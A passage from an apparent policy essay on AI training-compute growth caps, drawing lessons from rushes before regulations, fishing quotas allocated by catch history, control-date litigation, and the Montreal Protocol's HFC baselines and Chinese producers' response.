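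In all of these cases people were trying to escape a rule. Nobody earned a larger allowance by fishing, cutting or buying early, so A was zero. We can therefore learn little from them about how much more people would rush if rushing could also loosen the later limit. The slump after the 2007 truck standards also roughly cancelled the rise before them, but a slump after a growth cap begins would not lower a baseline that developers had already raised.

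### Rushes in AI so far

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to buy in advance. From 2022 onwards, Chinese technology companies bought Nvidia chips before successive US export controls. Their reason was the same as the trucking firms', since a chip that arrives before a control takes effect can still be used afterwards.

Such purchases show that AI companies respond to an expected limit on hardware, but stockpiling chips does not by itself raise a training baseline. A chip adds to the baseline only if the company installs it, powers it and uses it for training before the cut-off date. A stockpile would, however, let a developer use a larger allowance later, when others might be short of chips.

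A rule that depends on release dates gives a more direct test. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act sets a later compliance date for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A company planning a release that August could therefore have gained time by bringing it forward to July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff. If OpenAI had valued the extra time highly, it would probably have tried to release the model a week sooner. But one release can't show that the rule had no effect on others. Measuring a change in timing would require knowing when companies had originally planned to release their models, and they rarely publish such plans.

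The Act's incentive also differed from a growth cap's. Releasing a model earlier postponed some duties for that model, but it did not entitle the company to train a larger one next time.

### What a year's notice costs

A notice period loosens a growth cap in the same way as slow negotiations do, even if nobody rushes. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that governments announce a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, to start in twelve months from whatever level developers have reached by then. Fourfold growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the permitted rate gives

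0.6 / 0.2 = 3 years

so the notice period uses up about three years of permitted growth, two more than if the cap had begun on the day of the announcement.

The last column of the table also accounts for a rush. It assumes that developers double the size of their final run before the cap begins, which adds 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a year and a half.

| Notice period | Ordinary growth, in orders of magnitude | Permitted growth used up | With a doubled final run |
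|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 3 months | 1 year 9 months |
| 3 months | 0.15 | 9 months | 2 years 3 months |
| 6 months | 0.3 | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 12 months | 0.6 | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 6 years | 7.5 years |

Doubling is a guess, but it is within the range of the historical studies. A rise as large as the disputed 130% in the Phoenix Islands would add 0.36 orders of magnitude, or 1.8 years of permitted growth. A rise of 30%, as in truck sales, would add about seven months.

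With notice of six months or more, ordinary growth makes up at least half of the total in the table. So a regulator who found no sign of a rush could still have allowed years of growth by starting late.

### How fast a developer could rush

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, the speed at which they work and how long the run lasts:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

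Suppose Larkfield has enough chips to perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second in training. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes it about 58 days. It could do a run twice that size in 116 days without buying more chips, provided the chips were free for that long and its training method could use the extra time.

If the law gives only 30 days' notice, Larkfield can add at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the same chips. It can't start and finish a new record run in that time. It could extend a run already under way, or move chips from serving customers to training and lose revenue. To add more, it would need more chips and the electricity and data centre space to run them. Electricity and space take longer to arrange than a chip order, unless another company has spare capacity to rent.

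Companies may also lack the skill to scale up quickly. AI Impacts considers it uncertain whether a leading company could jump quickly to a run of 10^28 FLOP without wasting much of the extra compute.

This matters less when the aim is a higher baseline. A company that wants to own a powerful model before a ban needs the run to succeed, but a poor run counts as much as a good one towards a baseline measured in operations. A developer could therefore repeat data, choose an inefficient method or train far longer than is useful. It would still have to pay for the chips and electricity, but it would not have to solve the research problems. A regulator could refuse to count runs that produced no usable model, though it would then have to judge which models were usable.

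If AI developers behaved like the fishing fleets, those with the most chips would do most of the rushing. A small developer may want a larger baseline just as much but have no spare chips to raise it.

### Short notice, interim freezes and earlier baselines

McDermott and colleagues recommend designing marine reserves faster, so that boats have less time to react, though they acknowledge that the long process lets scientists, officials and fishing crews have their say. AI rules involve the same trade-off. Lifland and colleagues think that the US government could require companies to slow frontier development with little preparation, but that more preparation would make this more effective and less costly. If a growth cap came with less notice than a record-size training run takes, it would rule out most new attempts to beat the record, while leaving companies a few weeks to organize their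 documentation.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins instead suggest phasing a standard in or rewarding those who comply early. Either removes the sudden jump in cost that makes people hurry. A growth cap could likewise permit 0.4 orders of magnitude in its first year and 0.2 after that. This would reduce what a developer loses by waiting, but the developer would still want the highest possible baseline. A reward for restraint would address that more directly. For example, if a developer kept to the cap during the notice period, a regulator could give it the same baseline as if it had grown at the industry's usual rate. That would remove the penalty for holding back, but it would also allow some of the growth the regulator wanted to prevent.

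An interim freeze holds activity still while officials write the permanent rule. In the simplest option that Lifland and colleagues discuss, the government would temporarily forbid companies to improve their frontier models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring companies to use compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any other chips idle. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

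The freeze has gaps. Companies might generate large amounts of training data before the freeze and use it once it ended, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. An international freeze might also need cruder methods at first, because governments would find it harder to check on foreign companies. Lifland and colleagues suggest that each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

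A freeze also has to take effect before the rush begins. If officials publicly debate an interim freeze for six months, developers get six months' notice. A legislature could avoid this by authorizing an agency in advance to impose a freeze, without saying when the agency would do so. Developers might then rush whenever they thought a freeze was near, but they would have to guess the date.

A retroactive baseline, such as the one Nardo proposed, reduces A to zero. (The ozone treaties sometimes chose baseline years that were still in the future.) An early baseline also stops ordinary growth during the notice period from raising the cap, but it does not remove L. Larkfield may still want to train its model in November because the cap will forbid that run in the summer. To prevent this, the law could combine the early baseline with a freeze, or restrict the use of models that developers finish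 after the control date.

Developers must also believe that the early date will last. If Larkfield expects companies to lobby successfully for a later baseline, it still has a reason to expand. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the legislature will agree to a later date, and that a doubled baseline would then be worth $100 million. The expected gain is $50 million, enough by itself to cover the extra cost of the November run. As more developers expand in the hope of a later date, more of them will have runs above the original limits, which will make it harder for the legislature to refuse.

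## What happened when fishing quotas were given out by catch history?

In the rushes described so far, nobody earned a larger allowance by acting early. Boat owners who expect fishing quotas can often earn larger ones by catching more fish beforehand, because most regulators have based quotas on past catches.

A quota system starts from the total allowable catch, the weight of a species that all boats together may land in a year. If regulators set only this total, boats race to catch what they can before the limit is reached. Hartley and Fina report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that Alaska's halibut season shrank to 24-hour openings in many areas. An individual fishing quota reserves part of the total for each holder, who can catch it at any time in the season.

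Regulators then have to decide who gets the first quotas. They usually base this on catch history, the record of what a boat or its owner landed in earlier years. Lynham (2014), in *How have catch shares been allocated?*, compiled the rules of nearly every major quota fishery in the world. About 54% divided the catch by history alone, 6% used equal shares and 3% held auctions. The rest mixed several methods. Overall, 91% used history for at least part of the catch.

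### Why an owner may fish at a loss

A boat owner normally stops fishing when the next tonne would cost more to catch than it sells for, but an owner who expects quotas to be based on past catches may have reason to continue. Suppose a fleet lands 100,000 tonnes over the qualifying years, the years that regulators will count, and the total allowable catch will be 20,000 tonnes a year. Each tonne caught in those years then brings 0.2 tonnes of quota every year. If a tonne of quota leases for $150 a year, the 0.2 tonnes bring in $30 a year, which is worth about $600 today at 5% interest. An owner who loses $200 catching the extra tonne still gains about $400 overall.

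The same arithmetic can draw in owners who have never fished for the species, or who have a spare boat tied up in harbour. It also gives owners a reason to report fish they never caught, since an invented tonne would earn the same $600 and use no fuel.

Costello and Grainger (2022) call this a race for allocation in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*. In their model, firms that expect rights in proportion to past use extract more than they would if they were never regulated. They also used satellite tracking data from 4,898 fishing firms to simulate a quota market on the high seas. In the simulation, the expectation alone of quotas based on catch history left fewer fish in the sea than no regulation did. No such market exists, so the simulation can only suggest how large the effect might be.

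### The clam boats that came back

*A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), by the economist Sylvia Brandt, provides some of the best measured evidence, from the surf clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Negotiations over quotas began there in the mid-1980s, and it was clear from the start that each vessel's quota would depend on its past harvests. A moratorium had kept new vessels out since 1979, but owners of idle licensed vessels put them back to work. The median number of active vessels rose from 119 in 1980–1984 to 138 in 1985–1989. After quotas began in 1990, owners could hold or sell a quota without keeping the boat in use, and the median fell to 56.

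Brandt compared surf clams with ocean quahogs, a deeper-water clam. Both fisheries received quotas in 1990, but people had generally expected quotas only for surf clams. During the negotiations, productivity (output relative to boats, labour and other inputs) fell by 5.5% in the surf clam fishery and 1.2% in the quahog fishery.

The boat count is stronger evidence than the productivity figures, because surf clam productivity had varied so much in the early 1980s that a drop of 5.5% was well within its usual range. But the boat count has another possible explanation, since regulators cut the time each vessel could fish for surf clams by 88% between 1983 and 1986, and an owner might have needed a second boat to keep up the same catch.

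The total harvest hardly changed because regulators capped it throughout. Owners who brought back idle boats were competing for larger shares of it at other owners' expense.

### Alaska and the best five years

Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas began in 1995. To qualify, a person had to have owned or leased a vessel that landed the species between 1988 and 1990. Those who qualified could count landings from their best five years from 1984 to 1990 for halibut, or from 1985 to 1990 for sablefish. As Hartley and Fina explain, each pound landed in those five years earned roughly one quota share, and holders were entitled to the same fraction of each year's total allowable catch as they held of all the shares.

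Counting the best years protects an owner whose engine broke down or who spent a season on another species. The number of years counted also determines how much an owner can gain from one unusually large catch. An owner who landed 10,000 pounds every year received 50,000 shares. Doubling the catch in one of those years would have raised this to 60,000, a gain of 20%. If only the single best year had counted, the gain would have been 100%. A growth cap based on a developer's largest training run works like the single-year rule.

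The regional council that designed the system ignored landings after 1990 because boat owners could see by then that a limit on entry was coming, and the council did not want people to start fishing just to obtain quota. It is hard to tell how many had already done so. The number of active sablefish vessels rose from 371 in 1985 to more than 800 in 1990, but American boats were also replacing foreign fleets, which had to stop fishing there in 1987.

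### New Zealand's fixed tonnages

New Zealand introduced quotas for 26 species in 1986, according to Connor's *Initial Allocation of Individual Transferable Quota in New Zealand Fisheries*. Officials there also based quotas on catch histories, but each quota was a fixed weight of fish, granted permanently, whereas Alaska's shares were fractions of a total that could change.

The quota tonnages had to come down to fit the limits scientists recommended. Mace and Sissenwine report in *ITQs in New Zealand* that the government spent NZ$42.4 million buying quota back and cut the remaining quotas proportionally.

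Speculative fishing may have made the catch limits too generous. ICSF's *New Zealand*, an account from an organisation that supports fishworkers, says officials estimated some of the limits from reported catches. It says those limits were probably too large because boats had been fishing intensively to build up their histories. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is right, the fishing raised the total allowed catch as well as changing owners' shares of it.

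Owners could challenge their allocations, and the appeals dragged on. Quotas were fixed weights, so every tonne an owner won on appeal added a tonne to the total already issued. The government then had to buy back quota, cut other owners' quotas or let boats catch more fish. If quotas had been percentages, the winner's gain would have come out of everyone else's share and the total would not have changed.

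The government later redefined quota as a share of the total allowable catch. It also gave past catches less weight when it brought new species into the system, and eventually began auctioning new quota.

### How a control date works

A control date is supposed to remove the reward for late fishing. In the United States, a regional fishery council that is considering quotas chooses the date, and the National Marine Fisheries Service publishes it in the government's official journal. The council then spends years working out the details, and which years of catch count is not settled until the final rule.

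A control date notice has little legal force. In the Pacific whiting fishery, the Fisheries Service announced on 9 January 2004 that the control date was 6 November 2003. Because that date had already passed, boats could not respond to the announcement by catching more before it. But according to Judge Ikuta (2016) in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, the notice stated only that the council "may decide not to count" later activity, so the council remained free to change its mind.

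A control date therefore works only if boat owners believe the council will stick to it. In the example above, a tonne of history was worth $600 and cost $200 to obtain, so owners can expect to profit from the extra fishing if they think the chance that the council will abandon the date is more than one in three.

The Fisheries Service gave much the same reason for keeping to the whiting date. It warned that if councils kept announcing dates and then abandoning them, owners would treat a new date as a signal to fish harder. Abandoning a date would also reward the owners who had ignored it at the expense of those who had held back.

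NOAA Fisheries' *Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska Federal Register Rules and Notices*, the agency's list of its own publications, includes a control date for Gulf of Alaska sablefish from February 1986. The quota formula nevertheless counted landings until the end of 1990, so any owner who fished less because of the 1986 date would have received fewer shares.

But keeping to an old date is legally risky. US fisheries law requires regulators to consider "present participation" when they limit access. Alaska's quota rule, issued in 1993, did not count landings from 1991 and 1992, and opponents sued. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld the rule. The judges accepted that counting those years would have encouraged the overfishing the quotas were meant to stop, but they thought the gap of about three years was close to the limit of what was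 reasonable.

### The Pacific whiting dispute

The gap for Pacific whiting was more than twice as long. The council took over five years to design its quotas, which began on 1 January 2011. Boats received shares based on their landings from 1994 to 2003. Processors, the companies that buy and prepare the fish on shore, received shares based on the years 1998 to 2004. Several companies that had done much more of their fishing or processing just before 2010 sued.

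The plaintiffs initially won. In December 2011, Judge Thelton Henderson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Pacific Dawn v. Bryson* that the government had acted arbitrarily. Regulators had relied on the 2003 date for boats, but had counted an extra year for processors and used data up to 2006 for overfished species. They had not adequately explained why the date mattered for boats but not in the other cases.

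Two months later, in the remedy order in *Pacific Dawn, LLC, et al. v. John Bryson, et al.*, Henderson told the government to reconsider by 1 April 2013 but left the existing quotas in force until then. Owners had already received part of their 2012 quota and could soon sell or lease it. Once they began to trade and fish, officials would be unable to tell whose quota to take back.

The council compared four sets of qualifying years. *Pacific Dawn, LLC, et al. v. Penny Pritzker, et al* (2013), Henderson's ruling in the second lawsuit, gives the effect of each on the permits of boats that deliver to shore.

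| Qualifying years | Quota that would change hands | Permits that would gain | Permits that would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 (existing rule) | none | none | none |
| 1994–2007 | 6.3% | 27 | 38 |
| 1994–2010 | 9.0% | 25 | 40 |
| 2000–2010 | 17.4% | 28 | 37 |

Adding seven recent years would have moved only 9% of the quota, because most of the current boats had also fished in the 1990s. Dropping the 1990s as well would have made a bigger difference, and 12 permits would have lost their entire history-based share. Under every alternative, more permits would have lost quota than gained it.

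The council voted to keep the old years, and the Fisheries Service agreed in March 2013. The companies sued again the next day. They objected in particular to 34 permits that had received quota despite landing no whiting after 2003. Twenty of these were for boats that deliver to shore, and held 10.2% of that sector's quota. The Fisheries Service replied that most of the owners had used the permit in another part of the whiting fishery, fished with other permits or kept it as an investment. It found only nine permits whose owners had apparently not fished off the West Coast or Alaska since 2003, and these held 1.3% of the shore-based quota.

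This time Henderson ruled for the government, and in August 2016 the appeals court agreed. Ikuta, who wrote its opinion, doubted that fishing six or seven years before the rule could count as "present participation", and noted that the government had not argued that it did. But the court held that regulators only had to consider present participation, and could give it less weight than other aims. It accepted their reasons for doing so, which were to avoid rewarding increases after the control date and to keep future control dates credible. The court also upheld the extra year for processors, because nobody had made clear until 2005 that the date might apply to them, and because a processing plant cannot move in and out of a fishery as easily as a boat can.

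The Environmental Defense Fund (2013), which had joined the case on the government's side, welcomed Henderson's second ruling because it protected control dates as a tool for preventing excess investment in boats. Nearly thirteen years passed between the control date and the end of the appeal. The government lost only when it failed to explain its exceptions, so courts seem to care less about how old a control date is than about whether regulators apply it consistently and give reasons.

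### The case for catch history

Regulators had practical reasons for using catch history. Hartley and Fina report that US law then prohibited any charge for the first quota shares. The designers of Alaska's quotas also wanted to preserve the existing fleet and feared that corporations and banks would win an auction. Free quotas reduced opposition from the people who already fished.

Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011) defend allocation by catch history on economic grounds in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*. They argue that a fishery's value depends on people who discover fish stocks, invest in better methods and cooperate to protect the stock. Granting rights to existing users raises the expected return on such investment and lowers the cost of borrowing for it. Economists often favour auctions because they give rights to whoever can make the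 most of them, but auctions can also discourage this investment. If a crew spends years finding a new deepwater ground and the government then auctions the right to fish there, the crew has to pay for value it created, and the next crew may not bother to explore.

This argument is strongest when catches reflect useful work. But a catch record only measures tonnes, so a clam boat that has been idle can earn history by returning to a well-known bed, without discovering anything. The expectation that catches will earn quota encourages people to race for fish as well as to invest. Beder objects that the largest quotas go to those who caught the most fish and fished least sustainably.

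Giving out quotas by catch history also leaves people out. Alaska gave no shares to crew members, partly because it had no official records of their work. New Zealand neglected Māori interests, which delayed adding new species to its quota system.

Costello and Grainger accept that free quotas may be politically necessary, but think governments can give them away without rewarding heavy use. Under their "reverse-grandfathering", existing firms would receive free rights, but each extra tonne a firm caught before the market began would reduce its allocation. In their high-seas simulation, this produced larger fish stocks than either auctions or ordinary grandfathering. A government would have to announce the formula early, measure catches before the quotas begin, and persuade the largest fleets to accept the formula.

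### What carries over to compute

A legislature could copy the control date almost directly by publishing a date that has already passed and later writing it into the final law. It would need to explain any exception, such as extra time for a developer whose data centre was half built on the control date, to avoid the mistake that lost the first whiting case.

Comparable records would be harder to get for AI than for fishing. When a boat sells its catch, the buyer also has a record of the sale. Alaska relied on official catch reports that identified the vessel and the date. A developer that trains a model on its own chips sells nothing at that point, and the detailed logs stay inside the company. Costello and Grainger warn that regulators can't use past years as a baseline if nobody measured activity at the time. They also doubt that many resource users are still unaware that limits may come.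 AI developers already know this, since OpenAI suggested limits on the growth of compute in 2023.

Historical records also become outdated much faster in AI than in fishing. The whiting control date was seven years old when quotas began, but most of the same boats were still fishing. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, which multiplies it by nearly 80,000 over seven years. A control date seven years before December 2026 would fall in late 2019, before Anthropic or xAI existed.

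Even if the baseline date were only two years old, a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would at first limit developers to runs about a tenth the size of those they had just completed.

The politics of a growth cap would also differ. Whiting regulators set the total catch separately, so the control date affected only how boats divided it. A later date would have reduced more permits' shares than it increased. When the Fisheries Service proposed to keep the old years, 15 of the 19 public comments supported the proposal. If a growth cap calculated each developer's limit from its own past runs, a later date would raise the limit of every developer that had grown in the meantime. Nearly the whole industry would have a reason to lobby against the early date.

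## How did the ozone treaties choose baseline years, and how did producers respond?

The Pacific whiting council relied on past catches. Negotiators of the ozone treaties also used past years as baselines for rich countries, but for most poorer countries they chose years that were still in the future. Producers there knew years ahead when their output would count toward the baseline.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of gases that damage the ozone layer. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, which were used to put out fires. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But HFCs trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The treaty's members agreed to cut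 HFCs as well in the Kigali Amendment, adopted in Rwanda in October 2016.

Each country's limit is a percentage of its baseline. These limits fall over time, while limits under a growth cap rise, but in both cases a higher baseline raises every later limit in proportion.

The *Montreal Protocol* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each tonne of HFC by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, so a tonne of HFC-32, used in home air conditioners, counts as 675 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and a tonne of HFC-125 counts as 3,500.

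### The baselines

The HFC rows below come from UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text agreed in Kigali. The HCFC formula for developed countries comes from *2025年 HFCの製造数量、輸入割当の限度数量について*, a notice from Japan's industry ministry, METI. The HCFC formula for developing countries comes from UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*.

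| Gases | Countries | Baseline | Year of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, first controls | Developed | 1986 level | 1987 |
| HCFCs | Developed | 1989 HCFC level, plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC level | 1992, adjusted later |
| HCFCs | Developing | Average of 2009 and 2010 | 2007 |
| HFCs | Most developed | Average of 2011–2013, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 2016 |
| HFCs | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Average of 2011–2013, plus 25% of HCFC baseline | 2016 |
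| HFCs | Most developing, including China | Average of 2020–2022, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2016 |
| HFCs | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Average of 2024–2026, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2016 |

The added HCFC component gives countries room to replace HCFCs with HFCs. It also makes their HFC limits depend partly on consumption from decades earlier. A developed country's HFC baseline includes 15% of its HCFC baseline, which includes 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption. Japan's HFC baseline therefore includes 0.42% of its 1989 CFC consumption. From 2036, Japan's limit will be 15% of its HFC baseline, so about 0.06% of its 1989 CFC consumption will still be part of its HFC limit.

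### Why some baseline years lay in the future

In every row for developed countries, the baseline years had ended before the agreement. In every row for developing countries, they had not begun.

Poor data were one reason. IISD's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), a day-by-day record of the Kigali talks, notes that the treaty's technical advisers struggled to get reliable figures on each country's HFC production. The treaty's fund had approved money for 144 national surveys of the gases replacing older ones. A country that had kept no HFC records in 2012 could not easily reconstruct its figures for that year, but it had time to start keeping records before 2020.

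Growth also made an early baseline difficult for developing countries. The original protocol had already given them a grace period in which they could increase their use before any limit applied. If a country's HFC use grew by 10% a year, it would more than double between 2012 and 2021, so a freeze in 2021 at the 2012 level would require an immediate 58% cut. The reader raised the same objection to Nardo's early baseline for training compute.

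The parties settled the exact years by bargaining. On the Tuesday of the Kigali meeting, Kuwait, speaking for the developing countries, proposed 2020–2022 for some of them and 2024–2026 for others. China's delegate said that developing countries' positions were very diverse and that two baselines would let each country choose the one that suited it. Canada complained that it was hard to negotiate, or to judge the benefit to the climate, without knowing which countries would choose which years. The technical advisers had estimated that the four written proposals would avoid between 26 and 76 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in developing countries by 2050, but they told delegates that they had not studied the effect of late baselines.

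China also wanted at least two years between the baseline and the freeze. The countries finally accepted the baselines, freeze dates and cuts as a package and adopted the amendment. Most developing countries would freeze HFCs in 2024, and India and nine others would follow in 2028.

Even when a treaty uses past years as its baseline, producers may have expected limits during those years. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs in 2009, and the United States, Mexico and Canada followed in 2010. A producer in a developed country could therefore have guessed in 2011 that limits were coming, but it could not have known that 2011 to 2013 would be the baseline years. By contrast, Chinese producers had more than three years' notice of their baseline years, and Indian producers had more than seven.

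### What an extra tonne was worth

For the first group of developing countries, the limit is 100% of the baseline for the five years from 2024, 90% for the next six, 70% for five and 50% for another five. Suppose a country produces one extra unit in each of the three baseline years. This costs it three units of production and raises the average by one, so the production it may have from 2024 to 2044 rises by

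5 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.5 = 16.4 units

One extra unit in each of the three baseline years adds about 16.4 units of allowance by 2044 and another 0.2 units every year after that. An extra unit in only one of those years raises the baseline by a third of a unit and adds about 5.5 units by 2044. The later group's schedule gives almost the same return on an extra unit in every baseline year, 16 units from 2028 to 2046.

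A permission to produce in 2044 is worth less in 2021 than one for 2024. At an interest rate of 5%, the 16.4 units are worth about as much as 9.7 units available immediately. If a producer expects to make $100 of extra profit from each unit of quota when it uses that unit, it can afford to lose about $320 on each extra unit it makes in the baseline years.

The HCFC component does not change this calculation. By 2020 the HCFC baseline years were a decade in the past, so nobody could increase the component. It makes the baseline larger, so an extra unit of HFC is a smaller fraction of the total, but that unit still adds 16.4 units of later entitlement.

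Inflating a baseline would yield much more under a growth cap. If a cap lets training compute rise by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, one extra unit in the baseline allows 1.6 more units in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 10 in the fifth. The total over five years is 24.4 units, more than an extra baseline unit allows over 21 years under the Kigali schedule.

Producers cannot raise their baselines by making gas and destroying it, because the protocol subtracts any gas destroyed by an approved technology. But they can make extra gas and store it. A tonne made in 2022 and kept in a tank counts as 2022 production, and selling it in 2025 uses up none of the 2025 limit. The producer pays for the tank and some interest but gets its money back when it sells the gas. Compute cannot be stored, so a developer gets little back from a needlessly long training run. It is also harder to verify that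 a training run had no purpose than that a gas was incinerated.

### From the country's baseline to the firm's quota

The treaty gives the larger limit to the country, so whether a chemical company gains from its own extra output depends on how its government divides the national total.

If one of a country's 20 producers makes an extra unit in each baseline year, its gain depends on how the government allocates quotas. If each firm's quota equals its own past output and all quotas are later cut by the same percentage, this firm receives the whole 16.4-unit increase. If the government divides the total equally, the firm receives a twentieth of the increase, or 0.82 units, after making three extra units. If the government auctions the quotas, the firm gets nothing free, although everyone may pay slightly less for quotas. Under the last two rules, a firm would expand only if the extra sales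 were profitable in themselves.

China chose the first rule. China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, in its *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft plan for the 2024 quotas, set each producer's quota for each gas except HFC-23 as

quota = (output in 2020 + output in 2021 + output in 2022) / 3

Only output that official inspections had confirmed would count toward a producer's quota. Factories that started up after 2022 could get quota only from other producers. A firm would get none if it had dismantled its plant or if inspectors had caught it illegally making other ozone-depleting gases. The ministry adopted the final plan on 6 November 2023, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*. The producer Juhua confirmed to investors, in a statement carried by Gelonghui, that its quotas would be based on its verified output in the baseline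 years.

Producers did not have this formula in 2020, but China had run quotas for other gases under the treaty since 1999, and producers evidently expected past output to matter again. Extra output by a Chinese producer raised both the national total and the producer's share of it, whereas in the surf clam fishery the total catch was fixed and owners could only take shares from one another.

The choice of gas also mattered, because a tonne of HFC-125 adds as much to the national baseline as 5.2 tonnes of HFC-32. If firms could convert quota freely, they could have built up a production record in HFC-125, the more harmful gas, and later switched to a much larger tonnage of HFC-32. The draft therefore let a firm raise its quota for any one gas by at most 10%, and only if its total quota in CO2-equivalent did not rise.

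### Chinese producers in 2020–2022

The ministry's *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, a note explaining its draft 2024 HFC quota plan, says that producers kept supplies fairly ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. The ministry based this on inquiries among companies in the industry. It is a credible source on what firms were doing because it had access to verified production figures and no obvious reason to embarrass its own producers. The note does not estimate how much extra gas they made.

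In *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近*, a report for the brokerage Pacific Securities, stock analysts Wang and Wang (2023) described a price war for quotas. The average gross margin on HFC-32 turned negative in late 2020 and stayed negative for most of the next two years. The average price of HFC-134a, used mainly in car air conditioners, fell from about 31,900 yuan a tonne in 2018 to 17,400 in 2020 before recovering to 25,700 in 2021. These figures are hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of prices in the baseline years as "relatively stable".

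Firms had also built far more capacity than they used. At the end of 2021, Chinese factories could make about 507,000 tonnes of HFC-32 a year, but they had made only 245,000 that year. Juhua, which is majority-controlled by a state-owned group, had begun enlarging its HFC plants in 2016, and most of the new capacity opened in 2020. It owned 24% of the country's HFC-32 capacity in 2021 but produced 44% of the output. This implies that Juhua ran its plants at about 90% of capacity while its competitors averaged 35%. If so, the company best able to bear the losses built up much of the production history that would be used to set quotas. Juhua's earnings per share fell by 89% in 2020, which Wang and Wang attribute partly to the contest for quotas.

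Low prices can have other causes. HFC prices began to fall in 2019, a year before the baseline years, and the pandemic then reduced demand. Excess capacity would have depressed margins even if nobody had wanted quotas, although the prospect of quotas may be one reason firms built it. Analysts who recommend shares in these companies also have an interest in describing past losses as a temporary investment.

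China's government tried to restrain the expansion late in the baseline period. According to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*, a circular of 28 December 2021 banned new or enlarged plants for five HFCs from 1 January 2022, except for projects whose environmental assessments officials had already approved. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants But Lacks a System* reports that the five gases made up more than 75% of Chinese HFC production. But the ban took effect after two of the three baseline years were over, and it restricted capacity rather than production. More than half of HFC-32 capacity was idle, so producers could have doubled their HFC-32 output in 2022 without building anything.

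### Inflated output or ordinary growth?

HFC output would have grown to some extent without the treaty. HFC-32 was replacing older refrigerants, and its share of the refrigerant used in Chinese room air conditioners rose from 39% in 2019 to 59% in 2021, by Wang and Wang's figures. Use of HFC-23, which chipmakers need for etching, grew from 1,180 tonnes in 2020 to 2,000 in 2022. The ministry attributes that increase to the growth of the semiconductor industry, and it let producers apply for HFC-23 quotas according to demand instead of past output. (The same gas features in a separate story about carbon credits.)

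Negative margins are the best reason to suspect that firms made more HFC-32 than buyers wanted. If air conditioner makers had been competing for scarce supplies, the price should have risen with output. A firm with idle capacity may sell at a loss for a while to keep customers or cover some of its fixed costs, but most producers would not do so for two years unless they expected something in return.

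Atmospheric measurements provide independent evidence, since gas leaks whether or not a factory reports it. Xiaoyi Hu and colleagues measured air at a station in northern China and estimated that the country's emissions of three major HFCs reached 206.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2022. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that wants faster cuts, reports their estimate in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth of world's*. Emissions were rising well before the baseline years. *Atmospheric Observation and Emission of HFC-134a in China and Its Four Cities* found that China's HFC-134a emissions grew by 14.4% a year from 2009 to 2020, a rate that doubles them about every five years.

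However, these measurements are a poor guide to inflated output. By the same study's estimate, less than 0.1% of HFC-134a emissions came from production and about 65% came from vehicle air conditioning. Gas made in 2021 therefore shows up in the air only as it escapes from cars and cooling equipment over the following years, and gas in storage tanks does not show up. China also exports about half of its HFC output, and that half leaks in other countries. Atmospheric monitoring is better at exposing hidden production that continues for years. It helped reveal illegal Chinese factories making CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas the treaty had already banned.

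Exports can also inflate the importing country's baseline. A tonne that a Chinese factory sells to Brazil adds to China's production baseline, and because Brazil has the same baseline years, it also adds to Brazil's consumption baseline. China's own consumption baseline doesn't change. Trade records would show that the sale took place, but not whether the buyer needed the gas or had stocked up at a low price.

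The year 2023 is more informative because it came after the baseline years and before the freeze. Output that firms had produced only to earn quota should have disappeared by then, though firms might have produced more to stockpile before the freeze. EIA reports that China consumed 769.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2023, only 85% of its baseline. It could raise its consumption by nearly 18% and still comply with the freeze. The 10% cut in 2029 will still allow 45 million tonnes more than China consumed in 2023.

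That gap does not prove that firms inflated their output, since the baseline also includes 65% of China's old HCFC baseline. This addition would have put the baseline above actual HFC use even if every producer had ignored the incentive. To avoid adding to a glut, the ministry left much of the HCFC component out of the 2024 quotas and reserved it for later needs. Prices rose in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, the Chinese household appliance association, so quotas had become valuable even though national consumption had started well below the treaty's limit.

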